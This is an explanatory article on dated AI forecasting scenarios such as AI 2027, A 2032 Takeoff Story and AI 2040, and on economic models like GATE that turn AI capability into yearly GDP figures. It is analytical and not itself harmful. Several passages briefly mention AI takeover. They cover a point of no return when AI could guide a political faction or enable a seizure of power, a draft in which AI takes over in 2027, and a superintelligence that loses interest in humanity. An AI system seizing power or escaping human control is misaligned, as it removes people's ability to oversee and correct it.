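# Year-by-year AI scenarios with GDP and capability figures, and whether the detail improves accuracy

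## What a year-by-year AI scenario contains and what its figures mean

A scenario is a dated account of how events might unfold, in which each step follows from the one before. Since 2021, a small group of forecasters has written year-by-year, and sometimes month-by-month, scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI). These scenarios include figures for company revenue, computing power, AI capability, employment and gross domestic product (GDP). They often lead up to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before.

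Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) is a short example. In this scenario, the four largest US AI companies approach $100 billion in combined yearly revenue in the first half of 2026, pass $1 trillion in late 2028 (around 1% of world GDP) and pass $10 trillion in late 2032. US unemployment rises from 4% in 2025 to 5% in 2028 and 10% in 2032, and the world economy grows by 6% a year on average. In January 2033, AI takes over all coding at the AI companies. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, follows within months in one ending and after about two years in the other. Dean wrote the scenario over three Sundays and no longer endorsed some of the details when he posted it.

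A trajectory is the path of a measured quantity through a scenario, such as revenue or unemployment by year. A point forecast covers one event or quantity, with a date and usually a probability but no story, such as "a 20% chance that US unemployment exceeds 9% in December 2032". Readers can't easily judge whether the story improves the figures until they know what the writer meant the story to be.

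### Best guesses, contrasting futures and recommendations

Some scenarios are forecasts. Dean calls his a "mainline" scenario. The best-known work of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a single path up to a fork near the end. Its writers said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they were not recommending anything. They set the decisive events in the year they thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later.

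Governments more often want a set of contrasting futures to test a policy against. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for UK policymakers, has five. For the first edition, its staff took five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition uses six factors, and its futures range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows after 2028, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* started with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, and narrowed them in much the same way. The UK office attaches no probabilities to its futures and expects the real one to mix elements of several, so it would make little sense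 to count four of the five as failures in 2030.

A third use of the word is for a path that the writers want people to follow. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by a team that includes several of the people behind *AI 2027*, is in its own words "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan, the US and Chinese governments agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan still contains forecasts, but they are conditional on the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives one example, that only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. If there is no deal, that figure is neither right nor wrong. The accompanying claim that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 is closer to an ordinary forecast.

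### Real GDP and doubling times

GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. It can rise because the economy produces more or because prices rise, and real GDP removes the effect of rising prices. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) puts US GDP growth in 2026 at 5.7% before adjusting for inflation and 2.2% after.

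Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become very large differences in output over time. At a growth rate *g* (0.02 for 2%), output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Real growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times |
| 6% | 12 | 1.8 times |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times |
| 70% | 1.3 | 200 times |

The top row reflects historical experience. US GDP per head has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, according to Moneywise, through two world wars, the Depression, electrification and the computer. Dean's world economy is in the 6% row. The most extreme case in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is in the 15% row. Anthropic gives the doubling time as 4.5 years, though compounding once a year makes it just under five. The bottom row roughly matches the economic model behind the AI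 Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s even on the slowed-down path.

### The capability figures

Economic figures reveal little about what AI systems can do, so scenario writers add other measures. The most familiar is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves. Scores are easy to obtain and check, but they cannot exceed 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. A scenario's forecast of a 2030 score on a 2025 test is therefore likely to be close to 100% and not very informative.

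The time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The main series comes from METR, a research group that tests AI agents on software tasks. The Government Office for Science reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Those two points alone imply a doubling about every three months. But the tasks are well-specified software engineering, and an employer can't leave a model alone for 12 hours if it succeeds on only half of 12-hour tasks. Dean's scenario includes a gap between test tasks and real work. In early 2030, his best AIs have an 80% horizon of one working month on an extended version of METR's tasks, but eight hours on a new set that more closely resembles real coding work.

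The usual figure for the intelligence explosion itself is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. *AI 2027* counts everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish, but its multiplier covers only better algorithms, which it assumes are about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). The multiplier is also a relative speed, so if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after ten years, researchers with a multiplier of 100 would hit them after about five weeks. Outsiders can only estimate the multiplier, because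 it compares a real company with an imaginary one that has no AI.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to define precisely. *AI 2027* gives 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for a fictional successor, Agent-1. The raw count doesn't reflect better algorithms, so forecasters also use effective compute, which adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model after training, and much of the work in an intelligence explosion happens at that stage.

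Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is well above actual revenue for the year. If revenue grows 10% a month, December's annualised figure is 1.6 times the calendar year's revenue. A reader who compares one scenario's "annual" figure with another's "annualised" one can therefore mistake a difference in definition for a disagreement. Revenue also measures what customers pay, not what the work was worth. Dean's typical office agent in 2028 costs $1.50 an hour and on many tasks does work for which people used to earn between $15 and $150.

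### Why GDP can lag behind capability

In Dean's scenario for 2028, AI revenue is about 1% of GDP, while AI does more than 10% of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy. There are several reasons to expect this sort of gap, even though it looks odd.

AI takes time to spread through an economy because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve it, and customers have to trust it. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep all but the most politically disruptive AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate targets for a forecast. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of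 that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, but the respondents clearly saw the two as separate events.

Falling prices are a subtler cause. Suppose an economy produces 90 units of care work and 10 units of software, all at $1. Ten years later it produces the same care work and 100 times as much software, at one cent a unit. Spending is $100 in both years, but output has grown elevenfold at the old prices and by 11% at the new ones. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) argues on these grounds that real GDP, which statisticians compute with recent prices, mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the United States and many other countries now chain together year-to-year changes, each weighted by the spending of the time. In the example, chaining gives growth of about 60% if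 the change is steady, which is still modest for a hundredfold increase in software. One reader of the essay objected that a quantity can grow enormously without doing people much good, citing a key performance measure in nuclear fusion that has improved faster than computer chips and has so far produced almost nothing of value. *GDP as a Measure of Economic Well-Being* (2018), a Brookings working paper, concludes that current methods may miss much of what consumers gain from new goods and from goods whose quality is changing.

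An intelligence explosion may also happen inside a company that isn't yet selling the models involved, so GDP may not reflect it. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's progress multiplier rises from 3 in January 2027 to 10 in June, while its strongest models are still used only in-house. The national accounts would record the spending on chips, electricity and salaries. But they value research largely by what it costs, so a month that produced a year's worth of algorithmic progress would look much like any other month with high spending.

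### The argument over GDP as a measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that GDP is a poor measure of both. Two definitions in wide use at the time relied on economic growth. Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would raise the world economy's annual growth rate tenfold, from about 3% to 30%. Paul Christiano had defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years (19% a year) before it first doubles in one.

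Kokotajlo objects that planning should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return both result from AI capabilities, but possibly from different ones, and each comes after its own delay. Unless someone can show that the capabilities and delays match, he sees no reason to expect the two events together. The point of no return could come first in several ways. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction but be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Rival superpowers could hoard their best AI. New factories take years to build, and a seizure of power can be quicker. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European empire. By 1700 Europeans dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output was still on its old trend and didn't take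 off until around 1850.

The historical parallel is the weakest part of the essay. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy gave population figures suggesting that growth was already speeding up by 1700, and Kokotajlo himself warned against leaning on the analogy. He also agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but he did not change his main point. By his account, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products will have such short development cycles that firms can deploy each generation and increase their output months or years before a much better one exists. They therefore disagree about how long deployment will take compared with the next big improvement, and neither had measurements of these delays.

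GDP is also worth keeping in a scenario because statistical agencies with no stake in AI publish it, the series go back a long way, and no developer can train a model to score well on it. Kokotajlo's proposed replacement for takeoff speed is a list of conditions (whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects compete, how strange the world has become), and he admits that it lacks precise criteria. He seems right that GDP is a poor way to time AI progress, but his argument is much weaker against using GDP to describe how rich people are and how much has changed for them outside the laboratories. However, if growth comes late even in the fast scenarios, ordinary GDP figures in the early years are hardly evidence against them, which makes those scenarios harder to grade.

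### Four meanings of accuracy

Readers can check a forecast for internal consistency and coherence before any of its dates arrive. A scenario is internally consistent if its figures agree with one another in accounting, physical limits, and cause and effect. A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Readers can judge accuracy only after the events, and people use the word "accuracy" in at least four ways.

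Dean's revenue trajectory rises from $100 billion in mid-2026 to $1 trillion in late 2028. If real revenue follows the same curve at half the speed, it will be about $316 billion at the end of 2028. If accuracy means that the whole story comes true, the scenario will have failed, as it would with a single wrong date. If accuracy means that most of the statements come true, the trillion-dollar claim will be wrong, but "revenue keeps rising" and "US companies lead" may be right, and the score will depend on how many easy statements the grader counts. If accuracy means that the quantities are close, the forecast will have been too high by a factor of about three.

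The remaining meaning is that the order and pace are right. Here the order is right and only the pace is wrong. Graders can express this as a pace multiplier, which is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted over the same period, so 1 means on schedule. The multiplier is 0.5 if progress is counted in doublings, because revenue has completed half the predicted doublings, but 0.24 if it is counted in dollars, because revenue has risen by $216 billion of a predicted $900 billion.

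## Written scenarios that put yearly numbers on AI progress

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021), the forerunner of *AI 2027*, partly because the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had asked for someone to write down world GDP for every year up to the intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a plausible and internally consistent trajectory himself, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

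### Each year given the years before

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. Each year is therefore his best guess given the invented years before it. He worked in this order because real events aren't arranged to reach a chosen ending, the way most writers' stories are. He found it hard and repeatedly asked himself what would really happen. At several points he kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a more plausible one. He fully expected the world to diverge from the story quickly.

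Despite Shlegeris's request, *What 2026 looks like* has no GDP figures. In its scenario for 2024, any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect. By 2026, AI assistants do serious economic work, capital is pouring into chip factories and the stock market is "going crazy", but world growth has not accelerated, just as it did not accelerate with the internet. This is still a forecast about growth, because a jump by 2026 would have contradicted it.

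Most of the scenario's numbers concern the inputs to AI. The largest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters (the values adjusted during training), take a year to train and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest training run up to 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By 2025, training that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. Better methods and cheaper computing each account for a tenfold reduction. Kokotajlo started from Ajeya Cotra's forecast of falling costs, but assumed that near-term progress would be about 50% faster and that companies would be a little less willing to spend. He had no similar starting point for chatbots. The day after posting, he learned that the chatbot market was already worth about $2 billion a year, and added a prediction that it would grow faster than the 30% a year then projected.

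### Trends, wargames and supporting forecasts

*AI 2027* used the same forward method, with more people and much more research. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked "what would happen next", wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. Restarting lets writers fix an early year when a later one seems absurd. The early years therefore probably aren't pure forecasts from the present, since the team chose which draft to keep partly by where it led.

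*AI 2027* also drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, and wargames in which people played the companies, governments and AI systems. Separate forecasts of compute, timelines and takeoff supply many of the figures. In the compute forecast, the leading company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s in late 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit of compute). OpenBrain has spent $100 billion so far and has 2 gigawatts of power. Once the next data centres are running, it could train a model with 10²⁸ operations in 150 days. The timelines forecast estimates when AI will be able to do all of the company's coding. The takeoff forecast starts from that point and estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each capability milestone to the next. It then shortens each interval according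 to how much the AI systems of the time would speed up research.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Money | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | | 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks |
| End of 2025 | AI companies' revenues have tripled in a year; OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion | |
| Early 2026 | Data-centre spending has doubled to $400 billion a year | 80% on OSWorld; progress multiplier of 1.5 |
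| End of 2026 | OpenBrain has $55 billion in annualised revenue and is worth $2.5 trillion | Progress multiplier of 1.9 |
| Early 2027 | | AI fully automates coding |
| End of 2027 | | Superintelligence |

The footnotes give explicit forecasts of benchmark scores, while the main text describes the same systems in words, as "scatterbrained" employees who do well under careful management. OpenBrain doesn't represent a particular company, so anyone checking its revenue has to choose a real company to compare it with.

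The team wrote with the year in the title in mind, though they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, a long guide to the team's later work, that when the writing began, Kokotajlo thought there was about an even chance of things going that fast or faster. By the time the team had finished, his median date for human-level AI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The month-by-month account of 2027 therefore describes faster progress than any author's median then implied, in most cases by several years.

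Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland made this explicit in a workshop they held while the project was getting started. According to *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, participants had two hours to write a scenario in five stages. They started with their median or modal year for superintelligence, asked what the world would look like if it arrived exactly then, and wrote towards that year, though they were allowed to miss it. They were also asked to write the likeliest story they could think of at that level of detail.

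### Dean's procedure

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended that workshop and by his own account didn't write a very good scenario. Eighteen months later he wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* and included instructions for writing a scenario. The first step is to forget any theory of AI progress and sum up in a word or two what the AI companies currently seem to be working on. The words for *AI 2027* were "agents" and "coding", while Dean chose "productisation" and "monetisation" for his own scenario, much of which, up to 2032, is about users, products and revenue.

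The writer then picks a handful of trends, preferably with several years of history, and extends them by three to ten years or more. Dean prefers AI revenue, followed by training compute, because such broad measures depend less on the quirks of any one test. The writer guesses what AI could do at those levels of revenue and compute, adds subplots with their own milestones, and decides how the American companies and the Chinese leadership would react. The writer repeats these steps until AI can do all the coding in the scenario. This process therefore determines the date of full coding automation, unlike in the workshop.

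For the period after that date, Dean asks how many factors of ten in effective compute separate an AI that can do all coding from superintelligence, and how quickly automated coders would cover that distance. He advises wide uncertainty here and suggests splitting the story into two versions, one at the 30th percentile of takeoff speed and one at the 70th. The writer then works out who controls the leading project, how much of its effort goes into safety, and whether governments slow it down, before writing a free-form ending.

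The table gives Dean's figures. The time horizons are for 80% success on his more realistic set of coding tasks, except in the last row, where the success rate is 90%.

| Date | AI revenue, annualised | Share of world GDP | Share of 2024's tasks done by AI | US unemployment | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $25 billion (mid-year) | – | – | 4% | – |
| Early 2026 | almost $100 billion | almost 0.1% | – | – | – |
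| Late 2028 | $1 trillion | 1% | over 10% | 5% | – |
| Early 2030 | – | – | – | – | 8 hours |
| End of 2030 | – | – | – | – | 3 working days |
| End of 2031 | – | – | – | – | 2 weeks |
| Late 2032 | $10 trillion | about 5% | about 50% | 10% | 4 months |
| January 2033 | – | – | – | – | 1 year |

Many of the cells are empty. Dean gives only three revenue figures, each ten times the last, so a reader who wants one for 2030 has to interpolate. The implied growth slows from about 2.5-fold a year before late 2028 to about 1.8-fold a year afterwards. The time horizon, by contrast, grows at an increasing rate, doubling every eight months in 2030, every six in 2031, roughly every three in most of 2032, and every month from October 2032. Dean attributes that last change, which sets off the final part of the story, to a "steep inherent superexponential", meaning a trend whose growth rate rises.

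Dean supports his revenue figures much better than his unemployment figures. For 2032 revenue, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* counts customers, giving a typical consumer AI company 3 billion users who bring in $400 a year each and a typical business supplier 500 million who bring in $4,000 each. For unemployment, the summary gives 7–8% for 2030–2032, but the body of the story reaches 10% by late 2032. Dean lists the job effects among the questions he answered by intuition. He thinks someone should go through the official statistics occupation by occupation, estimate when AI could do each job and at what price, and work out how much demand would grow as the work got cheaper.

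The best-argued part of the scenario is about lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. A Chinese firm announced a 28-nanometre machine in 2023, and the Dutch company ASML had reached that stage in 2008, so Dean put China 15 years behind. He assumed that China would advance twice as fast as ASML had, because it can take ASML's machines apart, hire its former employees and spend heavily. In the scenario, China therefore mass-produces chips with its own 7-nanometre-capable machines in 2027 and has the next generation of machines in 2031. After talking to experts, Dean moved this timetable from the middle of his range to around the 30th percentile. The robot figures had even less support. He based them mostly on "vibes" and the hypothesis that realistic generated video would provide the training data. By the time he posted the scenario, he considered three other sources of data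 more plausible.

In the slower of Dean's two branches, AI systems gain the ability to learn on the job only in 2033, after years in which AI companies have earned trillions. One reader questioned this overall trajectory, and thought trillions in revenue would be more plausible if the ability arrived soon and improved gradually. In that case, there might be no clear threshold to assign to a particular year.

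### A projection in conversation

Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, discussed how AI might progress up to 2040 in a podcast recorded in 2025. They extended Epoch's measured trends in straight lines and asked at each stage what the resulting AI could do. The early figures come from these extrapolations, while the later ones rely increasingly on the researchers' judgement.

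By 2030, they expected the largest training run to use 10²⁹ operations, about 1,000 times as many as in 2025. In 2025, AI companies' revenue was in the tens of billions of dollars and roughly tripling each year. They assumed it would double each year from then on, reaching several hundred billion dollars in 2030, and thought this would be enough to raise US economic growth from about 2% a year to 4%. They expected AI to write nearly all code by 2030 but disagreed about whether engineers would still review it. One of them would not have been very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, within five years.

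The main figure for 2035 is growth of 10% a year, with AI revenue in the trillions. By then AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person. One speaker put this milestone in 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050, and the other said 2034 after what he called "a little bit of thinking". They didn't go above 10% growth because AI without robots can only do work that people could do remotely, which Epoch AI estimates is about 30% of US working time. That estimate only loosely supports the 10% figure. One of the speakers had suggested that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. By that rule, automating 30% of tasks over a decade would add only three points a year.

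In the scenario, adding robots to AI makes it possible to replace nearly all human labour by 2040. An initial $100 billion buys a million robots at $100,000 each. If those prove useful, investors put in $1 trillion and then $10 trillion, which buys 100 million. The speakers allowed about three years for this, so robots number in the hundreds of millions or billions by 2038. This part of the scenario has the least research behind it. When judging how hard it would be to build that many robots, one speaker put world car production at about 100,000 a year, but the true figure is in the tens of millions.

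Edelman's rule for investment was that a field attracts about ten times its current revenue, and that each further tenfold expansion of infrastructure takes a year longer than the last. She preferred this to the assumption in GATE, Epoch's economic model, that investors weigh all the probabilities and are willing to bet heavily from the start. She thought investors mostly extrapolate a year or two ahead, because they don't know whether to invest billions or trillions in AI and don't want to overinvest a hundredfold.

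The whole projection is a mode, and at least one of the speakers had a median as much as a decade later, because he could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Both thought the exact story very unlikely to happen, but they wanted it as a baseline. Within two years, they argued, AI would look far more impressive in both slow and fast futures, and people might conclude that the fast ones were coming true. A dated set of figures gives people something to compare events with. The figures can serve that purpose without being accurate, as long as they make clear what "on schedule" would look like.

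### An economic model inside a plan

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The scenario's economic figures apply only if the US–China deal goes ahead, which the authors think unlikely. Hamamoto reports that five of the six put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%.

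The plan has dated chapters from 2027 to 2040. The two governments agree in 2029 and pause training, and research restarts under joint rules in 2030. Even so, real US GDP grows by about 50% in 2032 in Hamamoto's account, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a rate of about 85% by 2032–33. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of tradable permits for computing power, and the 85% rate is not far below that cap. AI systems and robots do about 20% of all work in 2032, weighted by economic value, and 85% in 2035.

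Fees for the permits fund a dividend to every American adult, which starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, a difference that the authors call "a concession to political reality". According to Hamamoto, the scenario's dashboard shows the employment rate falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, which conflicts with 8% of Americans having jobs in 2036–37 unless the two figures use different definitions.

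Dean led the economic modelling that produced these numbers, as well as the compute modelling. The authors are uncertain about the exact results, and confident only that AI will transform the economy enough for governments to build up enormous public funds. They also warn that automation makes cognitive work and manufactured goods very cheap, while land becomes more expensive because its supply is fixed. A dividend of $1 million would buy far more software or furniture than it would today, but perhaps no more land.

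The authors went into such detail mainly to test their own policy proposals, not to improve the forecast. They believe that most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which they succeed. For example, an outline can leave out what happens to smuggled chips, but a detailed story has to cover it. In the scenario, about 1% of chip sales have no traceable destination, inspectors use satellite images to find half of those chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Writing out these details can expose a gap in a plan even if the invented percentages are wrong.

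### What the figures rest on

Compute has the firmest basis in all five works, because chips, data centres and power stations take years to build, companies announce them in advance, and the trends go back a long way. Revenue comes next, with a short history of very fast growth. Sevilla and Edelman cut its growth rate from threefold to twofold a year and kept it there until 2030, while Dean lowered it in steps. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo pointed out in 2026 that extending Anthropic's revenue trend would take it to $10 trillion in two years, which he didn't expect to happen. Forecasters have to judge for themselves when growth will slow, because the past trend doesn't show it.

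The step from compute or money to capability is a matter of judgement in every scenario, although *AI 2027* makes it more systematically than the others. Dean tells writers to "make guesses" at this step. Sevilla reasoned that 1,000 times more compute would bring an improvement comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times more compute. Sevilla then imagined what such a model might do.

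GDP and employment figures are even further removed from the data, because they depend on the capability guess and on how quickly firms and governments respond to it. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gave no figures for either. Dean set average world growth at 6% a year without deriving it, and the Epoch researchers used rules of thumb. Only *AI 2040* bases its GDP path on a formal model, which makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't show that they are true. The scenarios present figures from long-running trends and figures from hunches in the same way. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, for example, gives $1 trillion in revenue and 5% unemployment for the same half-year, and readers learn only from the notes at the end how much less the author trusts the second figure.

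### Why the numbers stop

The trends these forecasters extend mostly record how fast human researchers improved AI with growing budgets. Once AI systems do the research, the speed of improvement depends on AI capability, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. Suppose that capability doubles in six months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The intervals add up to 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so on paper capability becomes infinite after five years. If each doubling takes 20% less time, they add up to 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months. Physical limits would intervene before either date. But it is very hard to tell 10% from 20% with a few years of noisy data, and assuming 20% instead of 10% halves the time remaining. In 2026 Kokotajlo thought that METR's time-horizon trend seemed to be accelerating like this, though the hardest tasks in the test had become too easy for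 anyone to be sure.

*AI 2027* also covers this period, but warns that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 are much better grounded than the later ones, partly because AI-assisted research would by then be changing the trends it extrapolated. Dean's last numbers for revenue, GDP and unemployment are for late 2032. He gives some quantities after that, such as a new type of algorithm that needs about a thousandth of the data, or a Chinese robot economy that doubles every month, but none of them continues a measured trend. He called the endings the hardest part to write and the weakest part of the scenario. Kokotajlo, commenting on a draft, didn't believe the ending in which a superintelligence loses interest in humanity, because Dean hadn't explained why it would get bored.

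The Epoch AI researchers stopped at 2040 because they couldn't estimate how quickly industry can build robots, how much faster technology advances with far more researchers, or how much difference it makes if those researchers are much cleverer than people. One said that by then "my forecasting fails" and things go "bananas". When asked how much power AI would use in 2040, one refused to give a number, and the other suggested yottawatts and then petawatts, which are a billion times smaller.

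*AI 2040* can give yearly economic figures throughout the 2030s because the governments in its story forbid an intelligence explosion. They limit the growth of computing power, and in 2035 they halt AI at the level of top human experts. The story ends in 2040, as the cautious move to superintelligence begins. Of the five works, *AI 2040* comes closest to the yearly GDP path that Shlegeris asked for, but he wanted a path that led up to an intelligence explosion.

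Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* stops at 2026 because he never finished it. He posted the first five years to get comments that would help him write the rest. In his draft for 2027, AI takes over, which he found "difficult and confusing" to write about. He later added a note because he thought many people who expected such AI to be at least 20 years away had read the published part and found it about right. They hadn't realised that he expected the same story to continue with an AI takeover in 2027 and a singularity by 2029.

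## Economic models that turn AI capability into yearly GDP

An economic model calculates the growth figures that Dean and the Epoch AI researchers set by judgement. Its builders write equations for how investment leads to computing power, computing power leads to automated work, and automated work adds to output. A computer then solves the equations for each year. A reader who doubts the GDP figure can look for the assumption responsible and change it.

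### From one year to the next

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, covers the whole chain from AI capability to yearly GDP. In its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the model starts with about $110 trillion of yearly world output, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of buildings and machines.

Part of each year's output buys AI chips. An Nvidia H100 costs around $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year. The price per chip rises if the world tries to expand its stock faster than factories and suppliers can manage.

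Another part of output pays for research into better chips and better algorithms. For algorithms, the equation is

growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

where *S* is how much effective compute one ordinary operation provides, *I* is research spending and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending helps, and φ determines how much harder progress becomes as the easy improvements run out. Chips have an equation of the same form, with default values of 0.14 for λ and 0.077 for φ. Doubling the spending on chip research therefore speeds up improvement by only about 10%. Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only with new purchases.

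The resulting effective compute is used to train AI models and to run them. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do. The automated share of tasks stays at its starting level until training compute passes a lower threshold, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase until it reaches 100% at an upper threshold. If the thresholds were 10²⁸ and 10³⁶ operations and AI could already do 10% of tasks, each tenfold increase would add about 11 percentage points. Running the trained models provides "digital workers". Their number is the computing power available for a task divided by the amount needed to match one human worker.

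Digital and human workers together make up the labour input. In the default settings, output is proportional to labour^0.65 × capital^0.35, so doubling the labour input raises output by 57% before capital catches up. The model then divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and the next year begins.

These divisions come from an imaginary planner who wants to maximise people's consumption over the long run. The software searches for the best plan over about 160 years and reports the first 80. GATE's figure for 2027 therefore depends partly on what the planner knows about the 2030s and 2040s, and isn't just extrapolated from 2026.

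### How much a cheaper task adds to output

The step from automated tasks to output depends heavily on whether plentiful work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, use a standard production function for this:

*Y* = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) *y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

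Here *Y* is total output, *y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines perform, and ωᵢ is task *i*'s initial share of spending, so the ωs add to 1. Σ means a sum over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another when their relative prices change. At σ = 0, production needs every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. At σ = 1, each task keeps a constant share of spending whatever its price. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and scarce tasks limit how much the others add to output.

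The matching price index gives the cost of a unit of total output:

*P* = (Σ ωᵢ *c*ᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where *c*ᵢ is the cost of a unit of task *i*, set to 1 at the start. If *P* falls to 0.8, the same workers and machines can produce 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much, provided that they can move freely between tasks.

If AI makes 10% of tasks ten times cheaper and σ = 0.5, then *P* = (0.1 × 0.1^0.5 + 0.9 × 1)² = 0.87, so output rises by 15%. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit is *P* = 0.1^0.1 = 0.79, so output rises by 26%. The last column of the table gives the results if the same tasks become free.

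| Elasticity σ | Output gain if 10% of tasks become ten times cheaper | Output gain if they become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10% | 11% |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 15% | 23% |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 17% | 31% |
| 1 | 26% | no limit |

When tasks are complements, the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how cheaply it does them. At σ = 0.5, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by 4, and making 90% free multiplies it by 100. Steady progress in automation can therefore produce a GDP path that looks ordinary for years and then climbs very steeply. The tasks that become cheap also shrink as a share of spending, from 10% to 3.4% in the example with σ = 0.5, which is the effect behind Wentworth's argument about real GDP.

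Nobody has measured σ for the tasks that AI is taking over. The value of 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues is based on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates fall both below and above 1. *GATE* averages 0.45 and 0.87, the ends of a range of estimates for the whole economy. Both models also apply a single value to every pair of tasks. The Anthropic Institute's version even treats a contract reviewed by AI and a contract reviewed by a lawyer as complements, which seems odd, since a client usually needs just one of them. This assumption limits how much the economy gains when AI does only some of the contract reviews.

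### Davidson's compute-centric model

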